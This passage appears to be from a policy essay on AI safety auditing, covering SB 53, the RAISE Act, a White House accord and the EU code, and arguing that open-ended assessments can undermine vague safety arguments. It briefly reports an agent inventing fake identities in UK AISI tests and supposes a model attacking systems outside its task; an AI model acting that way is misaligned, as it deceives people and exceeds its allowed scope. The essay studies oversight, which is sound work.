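SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, allows a developer that used no outside assessors to comply by saying so. An earlier draft would also have required independent audits. Disclosure still has some value, because a company may not want to admit that nobody outside the company tested its model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

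AB 1405 and SB 813 concern auditors. A registry could make conflicts of interest easier to find, but it does not require developers to give registered auditors access. Certification gives developers a stronger reason to cooperate if customers or courts value the certificate. The certifying body would have to set its criteria in advance, so it would mainly do audits, although it could make an open-ended assessment one of the criteria.

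President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), is not legally enforceable. Its external auditor would presumably check whether a company's controls work as described, as a financial auditor does, and could do so without testing a model.

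### Turning an unexpected finding into a legal duty

Lawmakers have a good reason to prefer audits and disclosure, because a company that faces a fine should be able to find out beforehand what it has to do. It would be unfair to fine a developer simply because its model failed a test that an assessor had just devised. But open-ended assessment is valuable because the assessor may find something that nobody thought to specify. An audit checklist written in 2025 would probably not have covered an agent that invents fake identities, as one did in UK AISI's tests, so a model that did this could have passed.

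Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by regulating the conditions of the assessment instead of its content. A court can check whether an assessor was qualified, had four weeks, received a helpful-only model and was free to choose her tests, even if no one listed the tests in advance. The EU's code covers many of these conditions, though not the freedom to choose tests. But a company can meet all the conditions and still ignore what the assessor finds.

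The code also partly addresses this. Before release, a developer has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or something else seriously undermines the argument, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because the model never attacks systems outside its assigned task. If an assessor sees it do so in a test she designed, she has undermined the argument, and the developer has to update its report even though no regulator specified that test.

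Findings from an open-ended assessment can contradict a developer's safety argument only if the argument is specific. A company that promises only "appropriate safeguards" gives assessors little to disprove. The AI Office could therefore get more out of open-ended assessments by rejecting vague safety arguments than by trying to list every behaviour assessors should look for.
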